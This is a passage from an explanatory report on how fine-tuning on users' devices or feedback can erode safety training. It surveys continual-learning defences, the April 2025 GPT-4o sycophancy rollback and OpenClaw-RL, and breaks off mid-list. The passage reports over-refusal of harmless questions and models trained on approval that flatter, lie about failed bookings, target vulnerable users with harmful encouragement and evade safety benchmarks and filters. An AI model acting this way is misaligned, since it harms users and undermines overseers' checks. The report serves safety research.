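| A (correct) | 60% | 84% | 1% |
| B (correct) | 10% | 14% | 97% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| KL divergence from original | 0 | 0.58 | 3.04 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers that the model already gives, so A remains six times as likely as B. Supervised fine-tuning replaces the model's usual answer with one it rarely gave, which requires a much larger change. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning of this kind ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. (The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the original.)

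They tested the explanation on a small network that learned to sort digits into odd and even after learning to recognise clothes. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. When they chose the digit labels that solved the task with the least divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far training moves the model's answers, regardless of the method.

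Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it can learn from wrong answers. To test whether this explained the result, the team tried a version that used only the model's own correct answers, and it caused just as little forgetting. A method that learned from wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, accounting for between 34% and 58% of the variation in the small network. Capping the size of each update, as Gboard does, may therefore do little to prevent forgetting. KL divergence is also practical to calculate on a phone, because it requires only the new data and a copy of the original model.

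These results are encouraging for on-device learning, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured general abilities, not refusals, and Cao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs a score for every answer. If that score is the user's approval, the model may stay close to its original behaviour in most respects but still drift towards agreeing with the user.

### What a refusal rate misses

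A refusal rate is the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, some researchers search the answers for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", while others use a second model to judge whether each answer is safe. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the two methods disagreed on about a tenth of 91,090 answers. In most of these cases, the answer contained no stock phrase but the second model rated it safe, as can happen when a model changes the subject or gives only a warning. Studies that use a second model may also use different thresholds for counting an answer as harmful. Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers, while Cao and colleagues counted partial help with disclaimers.

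A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether a model is honest or gives good advice when the request is harmless. The clearest evidence that a model can refuse harmful requests and still respond badly to harmless ones is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the training examples did not mention.

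On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user fed up with her husband hire a hitman. After fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time. Yet models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a test that measured only refusals.

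The insecure code was harmful data, but a phone might not recognise it as such. Training on secure code did not cause the problem, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the answers. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, so it may be less of a danger for those small enough to train on a phone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies considerably from one question to another, so it can be hard to detect with a short list of questions even where it does occur.

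## Continual-learning methods as protection for safety training

Researchers studied catastrophic forgetting long before chat models existed and have developed several ways to reduce it. Alssum and colleagues, who attribute the loss of refusals to forgetting, tested whether these methods also protect safety training. Their experiment simulates a company that fine-tunes a model on its own servers with data a customer uploads. The company controls how that training works, but it may not be able to control training on a device someone else owns.

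The main tests used a Llama 2 model that had 7 billion weights and had only been pre-trained. The team gave it safety training with 10,000 examples, half harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that sound harmful. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 5,000 school maths problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks. In some runs, harmful requests with harmful answers made up 10% to 30% of this data.

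### Penalising changes to important weights

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training error so that training avoids certain changes. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, the penalty is larger for weights that matter more to the old task:

error = new-task error + Σᵢ (λ / 2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

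Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value after training on the old task, and λ sets how strongly to protect that task. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, meaning how sharply the old task's error rises when the weight moves away from θᵢ*. A developer can estimate Fᵢ by averaging the weight's squared gradient over examples of the old task.

In the earlier example of refusals and emails, the refusal error was (w − 1)² and the email error was (w + v − 3)², with w starting at 1 and v at 0. The importance of w is 2, the second derivative of the refusal error, and the importance of v is 0 because v doesn't affect refusals. With λ = 2, the penalty is 2(w − 1)², so moving w to 2 would add 2 to the error, while changing v would add no penalty.

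| Training on emails | Final w | Final v | Email error | Refusal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same penalty on both weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| EWC | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that learned several versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced forgetting but kept the network from learning new versions properly. EWC reduced forgetting while still letting the network learn them.

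The example is unusually easy because v has no effect on refusals. In a language model, many weights probably affect both tasks. EWC also scores each weight separately, so it can miss harm that comes from changing several weights together.

### Holding outputs near the old model's

Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. To prevent forgetting, the model being trained imitates its own earlier version. Alssum and colleagues used a method called Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which adds this penalty:

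β × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

For an input x, h(x) is the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces, h₀(x) is the corresponding list from the aligned model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The weights can change as long as h(x) stays close to h₀(x). LwF compares the two models only on the user's data, so it needs no stored safety examples, but it may miss changes in how the model answers harmful requests that never appear in that data.

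### Replaying safety examples

Replay mixes old training examples into the new training data. The simplest version trains the model on the user's data together with harmful requests paired with refusals.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) also uses distillation. It stores safety examples along with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities. During later training, it penalises the squared difference between the stored logits and the current ones.

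A-GEM uses stored safety examples to correct the direction of each training step. If the user's data would change two weights by (3, −1) and the safety examples would change them by (0, 1), the two updates conflict on the second weight. A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the user's update and changes the weights by (3, 0).

The team also tested Refresh Learning, which combines replay with small steps that unlearn less important information, and Lisa, an existing defence that alternates between training on safety data and on the user's data. Another method, MagMax, merges models after training instead of changing the training itself. For each weight, it compares the total change from the pre-trained model after safety training with the change after the new task, and keeps the larger one.

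### Results on clean and harmful data

The next table shows how often Llama Guard 3 judged the model's answers harmful on three sets of harmful requests, along with the model's score on the new task. The training data contained nothing harmful.

| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: score | Reviews: harmful | Reviews: score | Code: harmful | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
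| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

The methods that stored safety examples (DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning) kept harmful answers below 2%. With EWC, the model gave harmful answers nearly half the time after maths training and lost more than half of its coding score.

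The team also tested a few of the methods with harmful examples added to the maths data. For the runs where 10% of the data was harmful, the last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | 10% harmful data | 20% | 30% | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
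| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |

LwF failed once 20% of the data was harmful. Its good result at 10% is uncertain, because its published rates of harmful answers after training on reviews and code are identical with and without harmful data. This may be a copying error. A-GEM's rate of harmful answers after maths training rose from 0.9% to 16.6% when 10% of the data was harmful.

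Alssum and colleagues conclude that DER offers the best balance of safety and usefulness. Lisa was slightly safer at 10% on maths and code, but its task scores were lower. The ranking also varied by model. On Mistral, 7.1% of answers were harmful with DER and 19.5% with Lisa. On the smaller Gemma, with 2 billion weights, Lisa was safer (0.6% against 4.0%), but it scored 21.0% on maths, compared with 32.6% for DER.

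### Separating replay from distillation

DER combines replay with distillation, so these results don't show how much each contributes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separated the two methods' effects in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained two finished chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, plus the same 500 safety examples, 350 with harmful requests and 150 with harmless ones.

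In one version, the model trained on the written refusals and helpful answers. In another, it was trained to match the original model's logits on the same examples, as in DER. A third version did both. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Method | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless questions refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
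| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on written answers made both models safer than they were originally, but Mistral refused two-thirds of the harmless questions in this deliberately difficult test. Matching the logits kept each model close to its original behaviour, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. DER's low rate of harmful answers in the Llama 2 experiment therefore probably depended on starting from a model that had just received safety training.

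A developer who is satisfied with a tested model would probably prefer to match its logits, since the aim is to keep the model as it was. Replaying written refusals produces a stricter model that the developer has not tested. Including more harmless examples helps somewhat. When half of the 500 examples were harmless, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless questions was 11 to 15 points lower, and its rate of harmful answers was 1 to 6 points higher.

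Scores on the three tasks were similar under every method, so one could not tell from them whether a model had started refusing harmless questions. The model's internal activations were also an unreliable guide to its safety. The team measured Mistral's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Matching the logits preserved this direction much better than training on written answers did, even though the resulting model gave far more harmful answers.

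In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) also studied training on several subjects. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 on medicine, law and programming, and measured safety with a score out of 100 that combined refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. Ordinary training lowered the score from 91.4 to 43.6. With EWC it fell to 52.1, and with 10% safety data added it fell to 64.8.

Their own method reached 85.2 and lost only 1.3 points on the new subjects. It uses 500 safety examples to find combinations of adapter weights that matter for safety, then removes most of each training step's effect on those combinations. It also penalises KL divergence from the previous version of the model on the safety examples. After each subject, a separate safety model judges answers to 200 harmful requests, and a drop of more than 5% in refusals triggers extra safety training. This happened three times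 in 15 rounds.

### Dropping the training examples that cause most drift

All the more successful methods so far, apart from LwF on clean data, need stored safety examples. Bach and colleagues avoid this by leaving out some of the user's own examples. They had found that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to refusals, so their method selects others from each batch:

1. It calculates the error on each example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the batch's average, leaving about 68%.
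2. It calculates the size of each remaining example's gradient.
3. It trains on the examples closest to the median size, keeping a number equal to 20% of the original batch.

The method would calculate gradients for about 34 examples from a batch of 50 and train on 10. The team tested it on three chat models that learned general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests, averaged over the stages of training.

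| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random 20% of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

O-LoRA keeps the adapter changes for different tasks from overlapping. Selecting training examples worked better than O-LoRA in all three models, though results varied widely between stages. A random selection of the same size helped much less, so the gain did not come simply from training on less data. Clipping large gradients on Qwen2.5 lowered the figure only to 31.2%, so the content of these examples seems to matter as well as the size of the updates they cause.

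Choosing the smallest gradients was even safer, with rates of 8.4%, 13.3% and 3.0%, but it lowered average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Qwen2.5 also scored higher on truthfulness when trained with gradients near the median (42.5%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (38.2%).

This approach could work against personalisation. In an audit of 10,000 examples, the group with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group. Bach and colleagues see no fairness problem because the filter removes examples for their format, not their subject. But if an owner wants short answers, the filter may remove the examples that would teach the model to give them. The tests also used ordinary datasets, so they don't show whether the filter would catch harmful examples with moderate gradients.

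### Learning new preferences without losing earlier ones

The methods above try to keep a model's alignment fixed while it learns something else. A personal assistant may also need to learn new preferences about its own behaviour. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address this in *LifeAlign*, where they trained Qwen2.5 7B on six sets of preferences in turn, covering instruction-following, human-like answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness.

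LifeAlign adapts direct preference optimisation. For each pair of answers, r measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred one, relative to a reference model. The standard loss is −log σ(r), where σ turns r into a number between 0 and 1. LifeAlign multiplies this loss by (1 − σ(r))², which is 0.78 when r is −2 and 0.014 when r is 2. Training therefore concentrates on preferences the model has not yet learned. LifeAlign also replays some pairs from earlier tasks.

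After each task, LifeAlign treats the smaller components of the adapter's change as noise and removes them, then halves the part of the remaining change that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks. For example, if earlier tasks changed only the first of two weights and the new task would change them by 4 and 3, LifeAlign changes them by 2 and 3. It halves the overlapping part whether it reverses or reinforces the earlier changes.

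At the end of training, a language model judged the answers on all six tasks. LifeAlign averaged 57.4 out of 100, compared with 39.7 for ordinary sequential training, 49.1 for replay and 46.2 for EWC. Training on all six tasks at once gave 57.0. On the harmlessness task, however, LifeAlign scored 54.4, below EWC's 61.8.

The LifeAlign researchers chose all six sets of preferences, and most are broadly compatible. An owner's preferences may conflict with the developer's, for example if the owner keeps rewarding the assistant for agreeing. LifeAlign has no rule that gives the developer's preferences priority, so it offers little assurance that those preferences would survive such a conflict.

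### What changes on a user's device

These teams did not test their methods on phones, so we can only infer how well the methods would suit devices. Memory use is probably manageable if the phone trains only an adapter. EWC must store an old value and an importance score for each trained weight, and an adapter has relatively few weights. Distillation needs the original model's outputs, but the phone can produce these by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

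Storing logits for DER could take much more space. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and its safety answers average 100 tokens. At two bytes per logit, the logits for 50 examples would take 320 MB. Recalculating them during training would save this space but use more battery.

Some methods also make training considerably longer. On a data-centre processor, sample selection increased training time by about half, and a KL penalty increased it by 42%. If sample selection slowed a phone by the same proportion, Tether's 13-hour training run would take almost 20 hours. Replay lengthens training less. Adding 500 safety examples to 5,000 others increased the number of training steps by about 10%.

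Sending safety examples to phones should be easy, since a few hundred short texts take up less than a megabyte. Fewer may be enough, because in the Llama 2 maths test with 10% harmful data, cutting DER's safety examples from 250 to 50 raised harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A developer might hesitate to send its own examples, though, because they would show attackers which requests it had trained the model to refuse. It could use public collections instead, as these studies did. Examples of refusals alone would not directly protect honesty, so the developer would also need examples of honest answers.

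Someone must also make sure the protection runs. A phone maker could build it into a system service that apps can't alter. With a downloadable training tool, the device's owner decides which data and settings to use. In federated learning, a client could skip the protection and still send an update, and secure aggregation would keep the server from examining it.

None of these methods can stop an owner who controls the training and wants to remove the model's refusals. The owner can set the penalty to zero, delete the safety examples or train on harmful answers alone. Even if the phone maker locks the training program, the owner still supplies the data, and Alssum and colleagues did not test training data with more than 30% harmful examples. The methods are more useful for owners who want to keep the safety training and might otherwise lose it by accident.

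A developer could instead make the model more resistant before release, so that the phone does not need to run extra protection. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) modifies the original safety training so that the model's safety score falls less when later training changes its outputs. In tests on Mistral and Qwen models, this preserved the score better during fine-tuning on Alpaca. But accidental damage from Alpaca's ordinary instructions is much easier to resist than an owner's deliberate attempt to remove the model's refusals.

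## GPT-4o in April 2025: a model trained on users' approval

An owner can also change a model's values unintentionally by rewarding the answers they like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had learned partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the model on its own servers and given everyone the same weights, but an assistant that learns on one person's device would probably also rely on its user's approval.

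### What the update changed

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. To make an update, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on good example answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

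The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a made-up example, a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the approval signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9.

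| Share of the reward that comes from approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training switches from favouring honesty to favouring flattery somewhere between 30% and 40%, but OpenAI's accounts don't give the real proportions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, blames too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report much the same cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

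### The tests it passed

OpenAI tested the update before release. The results of its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

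None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, and so could hardly reveal that the training had given those ratings too much weight.

OpenAI says that some expert testers who had talked to the model thought it "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during testing. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. OpenAI released the model anyway because of good results with users, and later called that decision wrong.

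### Withdrawal and changes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version over about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the earlier version as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. A rollback can only undo drift that happened after the restored version was saved.

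OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an early version and count long-term satisfaction more heavily in training. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

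### Measuring sycophancy

A simple test for sycophancy is to ask a model each question in a quiz twice, once by itself and once with "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. If the model is right less often the second time, the user's opinion has swayed it. Another test is to ask for feedback on an argument and check whether the feedback is more positive when the user claims to like the argument.

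Agreement alone is weak evidence of a problem, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore take account of whether each claim is true. They use a language model as a grader, which first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and then rates the answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). An answer counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. When a user asks how vaccines cause autism, an answer that calls the question "complex and still debated" would count, even though it never says the user is right. The grader matched the majority view of three human raters on 275 of 299 answers.

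### An earlier experiment with simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to please simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Their main model was a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

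| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or table | Not hearing about an error they couldn't see | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | Advice that led to a pleasant experience in the short term | To leave out the risks |
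| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. But few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so the team also ran therapy chats in which only some users, whom it called gameable, rewarded harmful encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user, and gameable users' profiles hinted that they were easily persuaded. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else sound advice.

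Invented ratings show why training would favour this.

| Model's behaviour | Rating from ordinary users | Rating from gameable users | Average when 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

The model learned to target gameable users even when the profile did not mention gullibility. In one test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit this even faster. In another, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor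 triggered by the user's traits, although no attacker planted it.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Scores often stayed the same even when every user in training was gameable. With 2% gameable users, the scores were no different from the original model's.

The first of the team's two defences mixed public safety data into the training. This improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in therapy chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Replay had worked much better at preserving refusals during training on maths or code. This is probably because maths training neither rewards nor penalises refusals, while these users directly rewarded the harmful answers.

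The second defence used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking test the model switched from lying about bookings to nudging people away from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to flag this deception as harmful, even though it had been told that users could not see the errors.

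The set-up was partly artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues respond that the 2% result holds if a small minority of real users would reward such answers.

### The effect of model size

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) reused three of these situations in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, testing 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half the users were gameable. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, using another model to rate five answers to each message as the user would. Each run trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on only 600 messages, which one person could plausibly send in a few months.

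Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful models were towards gameable users than towards other users. This gap shrank with model size in therapy chats (a rank correlation of −0.84), but grew with it in advice on risky activities (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

To find out why, the team gradually made the advice situation more like the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The pattern came close to that of the therapy chats only when writing style no longer revealed which users were gameable. Larger models seem better at noticing that someone wants approval. They also seem better at heeding a plain warning that someone is vulnerable, but most conversations with a personal assistant contain no such warning.

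Safety training offered some protection. In therapy chats, two models that had only been pre-trained became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as those two showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that training on users' approval can strengthen only answers the model already gives from time to time, and safety training makes harmful ones rare. But the protection may not last. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights showed no extra harm towards gameable users for the first half of its training, then became more harmful towards them than the two smallest Qwen models. Tests before training or early in it would have missed this.

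Of the seven safety benchmarks the team compared, only the sycophancy score was a useful predictor, and the link was robust only for advice. The simulated ratings may also be unreliable. When a different language model rated the same answers, its score was within one point of the first model's only about 12% of the time.

### How far real people reward agreement

Training a model on real users' ratings can have unexpected effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained to earn "love" reactions. Users tended to give these at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to say goodbye. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye at every turn.

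In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude: exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and a rating given at the time could not reflect that regret.

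The Meta study is partial evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers from three public datasets in which people had picked the answer they preferred. The table compares the preferred answers with the alternatives.

| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
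| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gaps are modest, and agreement was often correct. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, so people were partly rewarding the model for confirming true statements.

The one large exception was in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's users are the most like people rating their own assistant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences, so they don't know how much sycophancy would result. Their study weakens the general claim about human feedback, but it doesn't show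 that an individual's ratings are safe to learn from.

They did train a small Llama model, with 3 billion weights, on scores from an automated judge. The judge's written criteria stressed either a value, such as supportiveness or empathy, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained on criteria stressing the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite. The difference was 2.95 points, up from 0.34 after ten steps. This is a small effect, especially as the team had picked 20 values whose criteria were likely to reward agreement. Among values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

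Personal information had a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An assistant's memory can therefore make it more sycophantic even if its weights never change. The profiles were artificial and described people more clearly than real chats usually do, so the effect in real chats is probably smaller.

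### When one person gives all the ratings

On a personal device, an assistant would learn from its owner's ratings alone. GPT-4o shows that averaging over many people does not remove a bias that enough of them share, so an owner who rewards blunt criticism could end up with a less sycophantic assistant than the shared one. Assistants would differ more from one another, though, and because owners who reward flattery would get more of it, the worst would probably be worse than any model released to everyone.

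Local training would also remove the need to identify gameable users. With the invented ratings above, a shared model that couldn't tell users apart would gain from encouraging harmful habits only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. Below that, ordinary users' low ratings would outweigh the high ones. An assistant trained only by a gameable owner would get a 9 for encouragement and a 4 for sound advice, so training would favour encouragement from the first day. Williams and colleagues expect that giving each user a separate adapter would worsen the effects they found, though they did not test this.

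The assistant's answers also influence the owner, and therefore the next ratings. Suppose an owner is 55% confident in a business plan, and approves of agreeing answers 55% of the time and critical ones 45% of the time. Agreement then has a 10-point advantage. If each agreeing answer raises the owner's confidence by 5 points, two of them bring it to 65%, and the advantage grows to 30 points. If the assistant instead criticises the plan twice, and each criticism lowers confidence by 5 points, confidence falls to 45% and criticism has a 10-point advantage. The first few answers could therefore determine whether the same person trains the assistant to agree or to criticise.

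None of these studies tested this loop over weeks or months, so its strength in practice is unknown. Williams and colleagues' simulated users could change their beliefs within a conversation, but they did not carry those changes into the next round of training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fixed questions and list such interaction as something they left out.

It might also be slow. Most people rarely press a thumbs button, and they normally see one answer to a question, whereas Eshuijs and colleagues had ratings for five. Agents that learn from their owner's ordinary replies would have far more data.

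A sycophantic assistant on one device would be harder to notice than the GPT-4o update. OpenAI found out within two days because many people were using the same model, and those who disliked the flattery complained. On a personal device, the only person who could complain is the one whose approval produced the behaviour. Asking the owner to approve each update would repeat the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test, because it would evaluate the model with the same signal used to train it. The phone could instead test the model on questions with known answers, with and without the owner's opinion attached. Those questions would need to resemble the owner's conversations, because the standard benchmarks so easily missed targeted behaviour.

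## OpenClaw-RL: a personal agent trained by its owner's replies

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that can browse the web, work with files and carry out tasks on its owner's computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps training the assistant's model while the owner uses it. The training data comes from the owner's replies, which may thank the assistant, ask for changes or rephrase the question. Wang and colleagues published the system in March 2026 and revised the method and experiments in May.

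### What runs where

The agent program and the owner's files are on the personal computer, but the model's weights are on a server. For each response, the agent sends the conversation to the server, which runs the model and returns the text. The server also scores the owner's replies and trains the weights. In the experiments, it had eight GPUs.

| Job on the server | Processors |
|---|---|
| Training the weights | 4 |
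| Answering the agent's requests | 2 |
| Scoring replies and writing hints | 1 |
| Calculating how the hints would change an answer | 1 |

These jobs run in parallel, so the owner can keep working while the model trains. According to the *OpenClaw-RL* project page, people can install the agent on a laptop, on their own server or in the cloud, but it learns only if the training server hosts the model. Training can use local graphics processors or a cloud service, and it can be limited to a LoRA adapter, according to the project's code repository, Gen-Verse's *OpenClaw-RL* (2026). The training data comes from the owner's device, but the training normally happens elsewhere, so whether private conversations leave the owner's control depends on who runs the server.

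### From one reply to new weights

Suppose the owner asks for a letter to the landlord about a broken heater, and the agent writes one full of bullet points. The owner replies, "No bullet points. Write it the way I'd say it." The following then happens:

1. The agent sends the reply to the server as part of its next request. The server treats it as the reaction to the previous answer.
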